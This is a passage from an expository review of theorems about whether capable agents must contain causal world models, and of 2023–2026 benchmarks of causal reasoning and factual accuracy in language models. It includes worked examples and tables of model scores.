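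An observer could work out a causal model by watching such an agent. Suppose, for example, that the agent chooses each morning between spiked and ordinary shoes before it can see the path. Spikes are worth 9 points more than ordinary shoes if there is ice and 1 point less if there isn't. The observer knows these values and sees the agent's choices, but knows nothing about how ice forms.

An engineer now chills the path on a fraction q of nights, chosen at random, and scrapes it clean on the others. The agent knows q but not what she did last night. If q is 0, there is never any ice, so ordinary shoes are best. If q is 1, ice forms half the time, and spikes gain 9 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4 points on average. In between, the average gain is 5q − 1, so an agent with no regret switches to spikes when q passes 0.2. From this switch, the observer can calculate p, the unknown chance of ice on a chilled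 path. The switch comes where 10pq = 1, so p = 1/(10 × 0.2) = 0.5.

Next, the engineer warms the path instead of chilling it. The agent now switches at q = 0.8, so the chance of ice on a warmed path is 1/(10 × 0.8) = 0.125. Temperature therefore affects ice. If a third factor had caused both cold and ice, and neither affected the other, the agent would have switched at the same point in both cases.

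Finally, she leaves the temperature alone on a fraction q of nights and scrapes the path on the rest. The agent switches at q = 0.4, which means ice normally forms on a quarter of nights. One night in three must therefore be cold, since ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.125 = 0.25. The observer has now recovered the whole causal model without seeing a thermometer or any ice.

Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost any network, if an agent chooses perfectly under every mixture of interventions, its choices determine the causal links and probabilities for everything that affects the utility. The exceptions are rare coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but not its average. The theorem also requires that no single choice be best in all circumstances. If wearing spikes were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing. Finally, the decision must not affect the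 parts of the environment on which the utility depends, just as wearing spikes doesn't change the ice.

A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the shoe agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.18 and q = 0.22, so the observer's estimate of the chance of ice on a chilled path could fall anywhere between 45% and 56%. When the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The observer may miss weak causal links but will not find links that don't exist. A third theorem gives the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for all of these shifts.

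Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a choice between two actions. Even when they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in utility between the two actions, the procedure found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The test shows that the procedure works even when agents make mistakes. It is not evidence that any trained AI system satisfies the theorem's conditions, because the agents were simulations built to meet the regret bound.

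### Many goals in one environment

The shoe agent has one objective and must cope with changing surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the reverse case, an agent that must reach many different goals in surroundings that always work the same way. In the paper's setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here gives the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each next state.

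A goal can be a chain of subgoals or a choice between chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer asks the robot to push it ten times and offers two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must choose between them with its first move. It can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the likelier outcome. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%.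 A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 6 and on "at most r" when r is 7. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More pushes would give a more exact estimate.

For a transition with true probability p, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, where p = 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

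| Greatest goal depth (n) | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The limits shrink as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must know the door's behaviour to within two percentage points if its competence extends to goals of depth 10,001. But an agent may know little about very rare events.

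Richens and colleagues proved that a short-sighted agent, however, can be perfect at every goal it must reach in a single step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of outcomes. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It could know that pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, without knowing whether pushing works 90% of the time or 9%. So the need for a world model comes from long chains of subgoals, where the agent has to compare plans.

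They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and recovered a world model from each one. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed low. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with an office or a kitchen.

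The second theorem yields less causal knowledge than the first. An agent might know exactly how temperature and ice change together from one night to the next without knowing which causes the other. This knowledge is enough to reach any goal while the world runs as usual. The agent needs to know more only if someone directly changes one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

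### How realistic are the assumptions?

The range of shifts is the most demanding assumption. Richens and Everitt's agent has to cope with every mixture of interventions on every variable that affects its utility. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects, and who must make good decisions there without first trying things out at random. A good doctor could do this for many treatments, but no doctor could do it for every possible change to every process in the body. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, which is plausible, but they did not prove it.

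*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the assumption that the agent is told directly which intervention has taken place, because real agents have to find out through their senses, which are part of the world. Richens and Everitt had already answered this objection. An agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to it too. This is correct, but few real agents will cope without being told. If nobody tells the shoe agent about the engineer and it can't see the path, it has no way to adjust, so it does badly and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

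Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered the case in which nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. For example, if two buildings have identical lobbies but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that reliably gets out of both must still have something in memory that identifies the building when it reaches the lobby. Yamin and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their result is much weaker than the earlier theorems, since remembering which building one is in doesn't require a map of it. To show that an observer could reconstruct the effects of actions from the agent's memory, they also had to assume that the memory holds enough information to estimate the value of each action for a rich set of further goals.

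The first theorem requires that an agent's decisions not affect its environment, which excludes most of what agents do. The shoe agent, for example, could not salt the path, because that would change the ice. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proof. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a similar result without it, for agents such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. Their method of extracting the causal knowledge relies on agents that choose optimally. The theorem about many goals does not need the restriction, because its agents already act on their environment.

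That theorem assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, but its result covers agents that can randomise only if their failure rate is below 50%. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two ways to succeed would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The last two columns of the table therefore apply only to agents that never randomise, whereas LLMs usually pick their words partly at random.

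If the assumption of full observation is dropped, even an agent that sees nothing must "contain" a world model if it is good enough at the goals in the proof. A blindfolded robot could wander at random until it happened to have pushed the door ten times, and it would never find out whether it had succeeded. To choose the right side of the bet, it would still have to know that the door opens 70% of the time. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on unlimited time and on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about its surroundings. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. What the agent must know therefore depends heavily on which goals one includes in "general".

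### What counts as having a world model?

In these proofs, the observer selects the variables, sets up the tests and calculates the probabilities, while the shoe agent only chooses shoes. The Alignment Forum post therefore calls the term "world model" misleading, because its author takes it to mean a separate part of the mind that represents the world and that the mind consults when it thinks. The theorem establishes only that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour. Similarly, economists can calculate a consistent set of values from a person's bets without showing that the person's brain stores those values. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

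An astronomer could work out a lot about the moon's orbit from a long enough tide table, but a sailor who looks up high tide in it isn't doing astronomy. Similarly, a table that listed the best shoes for every possible intervention would satisfy Richens and Everitt's theorem, because causal information could be worked out from it, but anyone who agrees with Block will deny that the table reasons about causes.

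Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the dispute to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected such models and argued that "the world is its own best model". The term "world model" has since become vaguer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for systems that predict the results of actions.

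In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by what happens inside a system. A network contains one if a simple calculation on its internal activity gives a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. To call the model "learned", they also require that the same kind of simple calculation would not work on the network's raw input, because otherwise the network did not have to learn the description. Perfect performance isn't enough to meet this standard. For example, they say it would be unhelpful to credit a program with a model of noughts and crosses if it predicts every position from a table of move sequences. Their definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work, so a system could meet it without being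 able to predict what its actions would do.

Chen and colleagues ask only for correct answers to counterfactual questions, which is a much weaker requirement. Ali Hasan, a commenter at Daily Nous, objects that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The man could answer every counterfactual question correctly without understanding any of them.

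The theorems do not show that capable agents meet Chen and colleagues' standard either. The shoe agent knows enough about ice to choose well, but it can't answer any questions. A system might also answer such questions correctly from what it has read and still act badly when someone interferes with its surroundings. Chen and colleagues also refer to counterfactual questions, but the models that Richens and Everitt recover give only the effects of interventions. Such a model couldn't distinguish the two worlds in which hidden coins decided which patients lived, unless the coin was one of its variables.

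How a system reaches its answers matters for causal *reasoning*, as opposed to causal knowledge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that requiring a world model for reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. It points out that mathematicians and logicians reason from explicit rules that they don't have to learn by moving about in the world. This is a fair objection to requiring world models for reasoning in general, but reasoning about causes needs some information about causes, and the theorems concern only that information.

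They do make it impractical to memorize every answer, though. A yes-or-no variable can be left alone, set to yes, set to no, or reversed. With four options for each of 30 variables, there are 4³⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion, even without mixing them. No agent could store a separate answer for each, so an agent that coped with all of them would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. This is an argument about the most likely explanation, and it is weak for an agent that has coped with only a handful of changes.

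Quanta describes a language model that researchers from Harvard and MIT trained to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. It had apparently learned a patchwork of local rules instead of a consistent street map. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, because an agent that does well only under familiar conditions does not need a causal model. The result also shows why good performance on a fixed test is weak evidence of a causal model.

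### Does a definition still need to list causal reasoning?

A definition that already required good decisions under a wide range of interventions would not need a separate entry for causal knowledge. Any agent that met that requirement would already have causal knowledge, so the entry would count the same ability twice.

Richens and Everitt's agent has to do well under every shift, and few published definitions require anything like that. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework consists mostly of fixed tests, and someone could do well on them without facing a single intervention. Legg and Hutter's measure is closer, but it is a weighted total, so an agent can make up for doing badly in some environments by doing well in others. A high score on either one therefore doesn't guarantee causal knowledge, and a definition of this kind that doesn't list causal reasoning as a requirement doesn't require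 it indirectly either.

Humans don't meet the condition either. They make serious mistakes under many changes that they could in principle have foreseen, yet they are the agreed example of general intelligence. The theorems therefore can't show that general intelligence requires a complete causal model of anything. They support the weaker claim that an agent needs more causal knowledge as it has to cope with more kinds of interference and pursue longer plans. That claim implies that any agent that deserves to be called general needs some causal knowledge, though no theorem establishes how much.

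Tests of causal knowledge would be useful even if the definition made the entry redundant, because nobody can test every possible shift. Suppose a second shoe agent knows that cold and ice go together but believes that ice causes the cold. On ordinary mornings, it can predict ice from a thermometer as accurately as the first agent. When the engineer chills the path on a fraction q of nights, the second agent assumes that the chance of ice on those nights is still the usual 25%, so it doesn't switch to spikes until q reaches 0.4. When q is between 0.2 and 0.4, it wears the wrong shoes and loses up to one point each morning. Asking it whether chilling the path would produce ice could have revealed the mistake before the engineer arrived.

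## How well do current AI systems reason about causes?

Since 2023, researchers have tested LLMs on thousands of causal questions and, more recently, on analysing data and repairing faulty systems. The best models now do well when they are given a precise causal question. They do worse when they have to decide what to find out, or notice that the data can't answer the question.

### The tests of 2023

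CLadder, a program released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about causes. It picks a small network of causes, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types spanning all three of Pearl's levels, then turns them into a short story. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), models at the time of CLadder's release scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and Jin's team warned that LLMs might be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

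In Corr2Cause, another test from Jin's group, models were told which variables were correlated and had to judge whether a causal claim followed. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that they performed close to chance. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported better results in the same year as Corr2Cause, with GPT models beating earlier methods on counterfactual questions. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that those questions were simple. Each stated one premise and asked what would have happened without it.

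Matej Zečević and colleagues attributed such mixed results to LLMs being "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text without reasoning about causes. If so, a model should do well on questions about smoking and cancer but badly on anything unfamiliar. When Jin's team replaced the nouns in CLadder's stories with nonsense words, the scores hardly changed. This seems to count against the theory, but a model can also pick up patterns that don't depend on the nouns.

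### Passing a causal test without causal reasoning

By 2026, models that reason at length before answering regularly scored over 90% on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program to find out what such a score means.

They found that many CLadder questions can be answered with a shortcut. A typical question gives the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, then asks whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when the story includes seven probabilities. That shortcut would have failed on the useless drug, which looked effective in the hospital's records. CLadder evidently has too few cases like that to be a good test of causal reasoning.

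Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many simple decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It got 87% right, about the same as current LLMs. They also tested four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder, which scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 sample questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. Copies of CLadder have been widely available online since 2023, so newer LLMs may well have been trained on similar questions. Writing new questions prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn patterns in how the program writes them.

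Next they deleted information needed for the correct calculation. Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered five frontier models' scores by at most 4.2 percentage points. Without probabilities that the answer depends on, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

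This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't demonstrate causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason about causes. A model that can reason about causes might still use a shortcut that works, and when a question doesn't describe the causes, it might sensibly assume the simplest arrangement. Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, and every frontier model scored about 50%, which is chance level. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% there, so CounterBench seems to have exploitable patterns too. The frontier models' scores are also hard to reconcile with how well they do on other unfamiliar problems.

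### A question with no answer

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) built a test in which the correct response is sometimes to decline to answer. They gave twelve AI agents short stories, tables of invented data and standard data-analysis software. A hidden causal model generated each table, so the researchers knew the right answers.

In one item, farmers in a dry region get a subsidy for irrigating their land. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through the subsoil, which nobody has measured. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and permeable subsoil reduces it. The agent has to say which measured variables it must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. It can also reply that adjustment won't work but another method will, or that no method can estimate the effect from the data.

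Some made-up figures show what is at stake. Suppose there are four equally large groups of farms, with these erosion rates in tons per hectare:

| | Small subsidy | Large subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable subsoil | 1 (not irrigated) | 3 (irrigated) |
| Impermeable subsoil | 6 (not irrigated) | 6 (not irrigated) |

The irrigated farms lose less soil than the others, 3 tons compared with an average of 4.3, because they all have permeable subsoil. A careless agent compares the two averages and concludes that irrigation protects the soil. Adjusting for the subsidy makes this error worse because it widens the gap. Among farms with a large subsidy, the irrigated ones lose 3 tons and the others 6.

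A more careful agent treats the subsidy as a natural experiment. Farms with a large subsidy average 4.5 tons and farms with a small one 3.5, a difference of 1 ton. Only half of the farms irrigate in response to the larger subsidy, so the effect on those farms must be 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 tons. This estimate is correct for permeable subsoil, so it is tempting to reply that some other method will work.

It is still the wrong reply, because the question is about the average over all farms. Nobody irrigates impermeable land, so the table doesn't show what irrigation would do there. If it would add 2 tons, the average effect is 2, but if it would add 10, the average is 6. The right answer is that the data are not enough to determine the average effect.

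An economist might object that researchers often assume an effect is the same everywhere, in which case 2 tons is a good estimate. Unless the instructions rule out that assumption, the item partly tests whether the agent shares the examiners' conventions. This affects how to interpret the results, because Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when it couldn't, usually because of a variable like the subsidy.

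All twelve agents could work out from a story which variables influenced which. They differed much more in judging whether a question had an answer. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the items marked simply right or wrong in an exam modelled on real datasets, and 90% in a harder one. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, passed 59% and 47%. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still recognised only about half of the unanswerable ones.

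Astra was weaker at stating how uncertain its estimates were, so three other models overtook it in the overall ranking for the harder exam. One of them was Claude Fable 5.1, whose scores on the easier exam are artificially low because its maker's safety system blocked some of the tasks.

### Finding out what is wrong

Leban and colleagues supplied the data, whereas Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, made agents collect their own. Each of their repair tasks describes a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments before it recommends a fix and explains the cause. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their effects at random, so remembering how greenhouses work is little help.

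A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best known fix. GPT-6 Astra found a passing fix in 53% of the systems, and in 43% it also explained the cause correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 13% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open model did both in less than 4%. OpenAI has since released a stronger model than any of these.

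Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues traced where the investigations failed. In its first run, Astra tested a control that mattered, by itself and in the helpful direction, in 89% of the systems, but found a working combination of settings in only 50%. Opus 5.5 often failed earlier, testing the right control in the right direction in only 44%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems in which two separate faults had each caused part of the loss.

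Random settings fixed 13% of the systems, and a short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them fixed 51%, nearly as many as Astra. So a successful repair by itself is little evidence of causal understanding. A correct explanation of the fault is better evidence, since the script was poor at stating what had gone wrong.

The agents were also handicapped by having access to only their latest result and their own notes at each step. When the researchers gave Astra the full history, the share of systems that it both fixed and explained rose from 41% to 56%. Part of its failure therefore came from its harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, memory and tools, rather than from its causal reasoning.

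A second set of tasks gave the agents a specific causal question or decision. Opus 5.5 got 94% of these right with its best harness, compared with 49% when it answered without any data. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%, despite almost never completing a repair. Astra, the best at repairs, got no more than 77%. The three models therefore rank differently on the two sets of tasks. The paper has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of the failing greenhouses an engineer would have fixed in 15 experiments.

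### Designing studies and imagining other histories

Social scientists often can't run an experiment and have to find a comparison that serves the same purpose. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, tested whether LLMs can do this. They collected 744 published studies of policies such as tax cuts and student loans, described each policy and its setting to a model, and asked it to design a study of the policy's effect. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the design matched the published one. The main test used only the 74 papers published in 2025, to limit the advantage of having seen the published study in training.

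GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.578. Cooperating agents that divided the work into theory, method, trial analysis and criticism raised this to 0.665. All the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

GPT-5.1 chose the same statistical method as the published study only 49% of the time. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that didn't. Always answering "difference-in-differences" would have matched 57% of the studies, more than any of the unassisted models did. The models may be bad at choosing a method, but they may also have chosen valid designs that were marked wrong, because a policy can have several valid designs and the scoring accepted only the published one. The date limit also can't guarantee that the studies were missing from the models' training data, because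 economists often circulate drafts for years before publication.

Open-ended counterfactuals are even harder to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. There is no correct history to compare the answers with, so they had another model, GPT-5.4, judge them. Half of the score was the share of an answer's causal links that its text clearly supported. The other half was based on a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover.

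GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, scored highest, with 65 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 52. Models did better on science and technology than on history and society. Among the weaker answers, the most common fault was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Many answers also reverted to real-world conditions, for example by assuming something that the question had ruled out. GPT-5.5 made this mistake less than half as often as any other model tested.

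Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of causal links checks coherence, not truth, so a well-argued but false account could score highly. Human markers agreed fairly well with the judge. But no people answered the questions, so it isn't clear whether a score of 65 is poor or better than most historians would get. The top scorer, GPT-5.5, may also have benefited from coming from the same company as the judge.

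### Practice with simulated causes

Low scores may partly reflect a lack of training examples. Text rarely records what would have happened under different conditions, which nobody can observe. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) addresses this by having LLMs write small programs that simulate causal systems. Running a changed version of a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual in the simulated system.

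They used these answers to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The model read each program, whose variables had meaningless four-letter names, and tried to work out the value of every variable after a change. It then trained on its own correct solutions. Its score on new programs rose from 15% to 39%, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5. On programs about medicine, which it had never practised on, its score rose from 18% to 31%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

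The gain on medical programs suggests that the small model learned more than the quirks of its training material, but the skill is narrow. The model received a complete description of the causes and only had to trace their consequences, which is close to running a program by hand. An agent that can execute code could run the program instead. None of the training involved discovering a cause, which was the hardest part of the repair tasks.

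### How people do

People make systematic causal errors too. Suppose 100 patients take a pill and 40 recover, while 40 of another 100 recover without it. The recovery rate is the same in both groups, so there is no reason to think the pill works, yet people in experiments of this kind often say it does. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality, and some blame it for superstition and belief in useless remedies.

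Carro and colleagues gave 1,000 such cases to three models from 2024 and asked how effective each treatment was. The average answer was 76 out of 100 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 0 counted as correct. The models probably did have the illusion, since they rated invented drugs at least as highly as real ones, but the test exaggerates its size. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 100, which leaves out the correct answer. Some items also involved established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever. A doctor who saw 40 in 100 patients recover with or without paracetamol would be right not to conclude that it is useless. Knowing the facts therefore makes a model do worse on these items, unlike on most tests.

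Carro and colleagues had no human group, but Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 LLMs with 48 students on the same 11 problems. Each problem had two independent causes of one effect. For example, rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, rain is less likely if the sprinkler was on than if it was off, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

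The students did little explaining away, while most of the LLMs did a lot. The students also tended to treat the two causes as connected, although they were told the causes were independent. Most of the LLMs avoided this error. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) similarly reports that 24 of 30 LLMs explained away more than people did. The pattern was less clear in older models. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not explain away at all.

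This doesn't necessarily mean that the LLMs reasoned better. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and that rain and the sprinkler each always wet the lawn. If nothing else can wet it and the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained is 100% with the sprinkler off and 50% with it on, a gap of 50 points. Now suppose that something else, such as dew, wets the lawn on half of all days. The chance of rain with the sprinkler off is then only 67%, while the chance with it on is still 50%, so the gap shrinks to 17 points. Someone who allows for causes that the problem doesn't mention should therefore explain away less.

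Dettki and colleagues found that the students allowed for causes the text didn't mention, while most LLMs stuck closely to the ones in the text. The instructions didn't specify which to do. Sticking to the stated causes is usually right in an exam, but in a hospital or a factory there is nearly always a cause nobody has mentioned.

Precup and her co-authors used problems with definite answers. In their blicket detector experiment, two of four objects could switch on the machine, either separately or only together. The adults and models had to name the right objects and the right rule. There were 32 possible solutions, so a guesser would be right about 3% of the time.

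| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (51 for each rule) | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded on the harder rule, it used about as many tests as successful adults did. Precup and her co-authors write that the models still trail the best people on this rule, but the researchers picked those people because their answers were perfect, so no model could have been more accurate. All six models are from 2025 or earlier.

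*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which LLM agents also did worse when a combination of objects was needed. Young children often don't have this difficulty. In older studies, where people watched somebody else's tests, preschoolers accepted that two objects could be needed together more readily than adults did. Choosing their own tests helped adults. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who did so identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched another participant's tests.

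### From scores to a definition

If luck, memory and surface cues can't explain a success, it shows that the system has the capacity. GPT-5's results on the machine come close to this standard. Its training data may have described blicket detectors, but couldn't have included which two of the four objects worked this time. At least some LLMs therefore do more than repeat causal facts. A failure is harder to interpret because it can come from a short memory, an unclear question or a convention that the system doesn't share.

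Measuring reliability takes repeated trials. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the same repair tasks three times and succeeded on 43%, 22% and 31% of them. GPT-6 Astra was steadier on the harder CausalDS exam, where it passed 87% of a fixed set of items in all three attempts. Most scores come from a single attempt, so a difference of a few points between two models is often due to chance.

Even a perfect measurement of causal reasoning would not show whether a definition of general intelligence should require it, or at what level. One possible standard is an average adult's performance on the machine, which GPT-5 reached in 2025. A stricter one is repairing a system with two separate faults, which every model tested so far has failed to do and most adults might fail to do too.

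The human results limit how high the standard can be. A third of the adults failed to solve the harder version of the machine, even though it had only four objects and they could run as many tests as they wanted. These adults are all generally intelligent, so a definition that required success on that problem would be wrong.

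## How well can current AI systems tell truth from falsehood?

Even flawless causal reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion if it starts from a false premise. The best models of late 2026 answer most hard factual questions correctly, so the reputation of LLMs for confidently stating falsehoods is partly out of date. However, these models still answer many questions that they should decline.

"Telling truth from falsehood" can mean at least five abilities. Suppose a patient tells a nurse that antibiotics cure colds.

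1. *Being right.* The nurse knows that antibiotics don't cure colds.
2. *Knowing how likely one is to be right.* She feels surer of this than of the dose of a rare drug, and she really is right more often about the things she feels surer of.
3. *Having an internal state that tracks truth.* Even if she nods to keep the peace, something in her head still registers that the claim is false.
4. *Distinguishing what someone believes from what is so.* She can write in the notes that the patient believes antibiotics cure colds, whatever she thinks of the belief.
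5. *Checking a claim.* If she has doubts, she knows how to find out.

LLMs are as uneven in these abilities as people, who can have some without the others. For example, a quiz champion may be badly overconfident, and a careful student may know little but check everything.

### Being right

Researchers must define an error before they can count how many a model makes. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while those who study general knowledge might call it true. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the standard of truth for every test (a document, a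 database or the real world) and which source takes priority if two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard.

They describe hallucination as a fault in the model's internal picture of the world, but their formal definition depends only on the answer. A model that contained the right information but stated something else would also count as hallucinating. Counting false statements therefore measures how often a model is right, but not what information it had.

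The simplest test is to ask a model whether a given statement is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study by Suzgun and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which tested 24 LLMs on 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. Older models scored 84.8% and 71.5%, so they too often accepted false statements as true. Accuracy on both kinds of statement matters because a system that called everything true would score 100% on the true ones.

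Current models do better than that on easy questions, though not every time. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, asks questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues, who built the test, report that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. The best model reached 92.4% by that stricter standard, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Many of the failures are therefore on questions that the model can answer. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so not all of them are failures to tell truth from falsehood.

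### Why a model trained on true sentences produces false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that learns to predict text will produce certain kinds of errors even if every sentence it learns from is true.

Their proof connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are true and half are false. The true ones come from the training text, in proportion to how often they occur there. The false ones are a random selection from all plausible errors. Any LLM can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors, and say that the model accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. Then

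error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The terms are as follows:

- The *error rate* is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of plausible valid statements, including admissions of ignorance. It is usually tiny compared with |E|.
- δ measures a gap in calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

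Each of the two ways to fail the quiz produces the factor of two. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the 1/(2|E|) probability that the statement appears on the quiz. Now suppose the model rejects some true statements that make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the quiz. If δ is zero, statements the model rejects also make up 10% of its own output. Nearly all of that 10% must be errors, because there are at most |V| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of 1/|E| or less.

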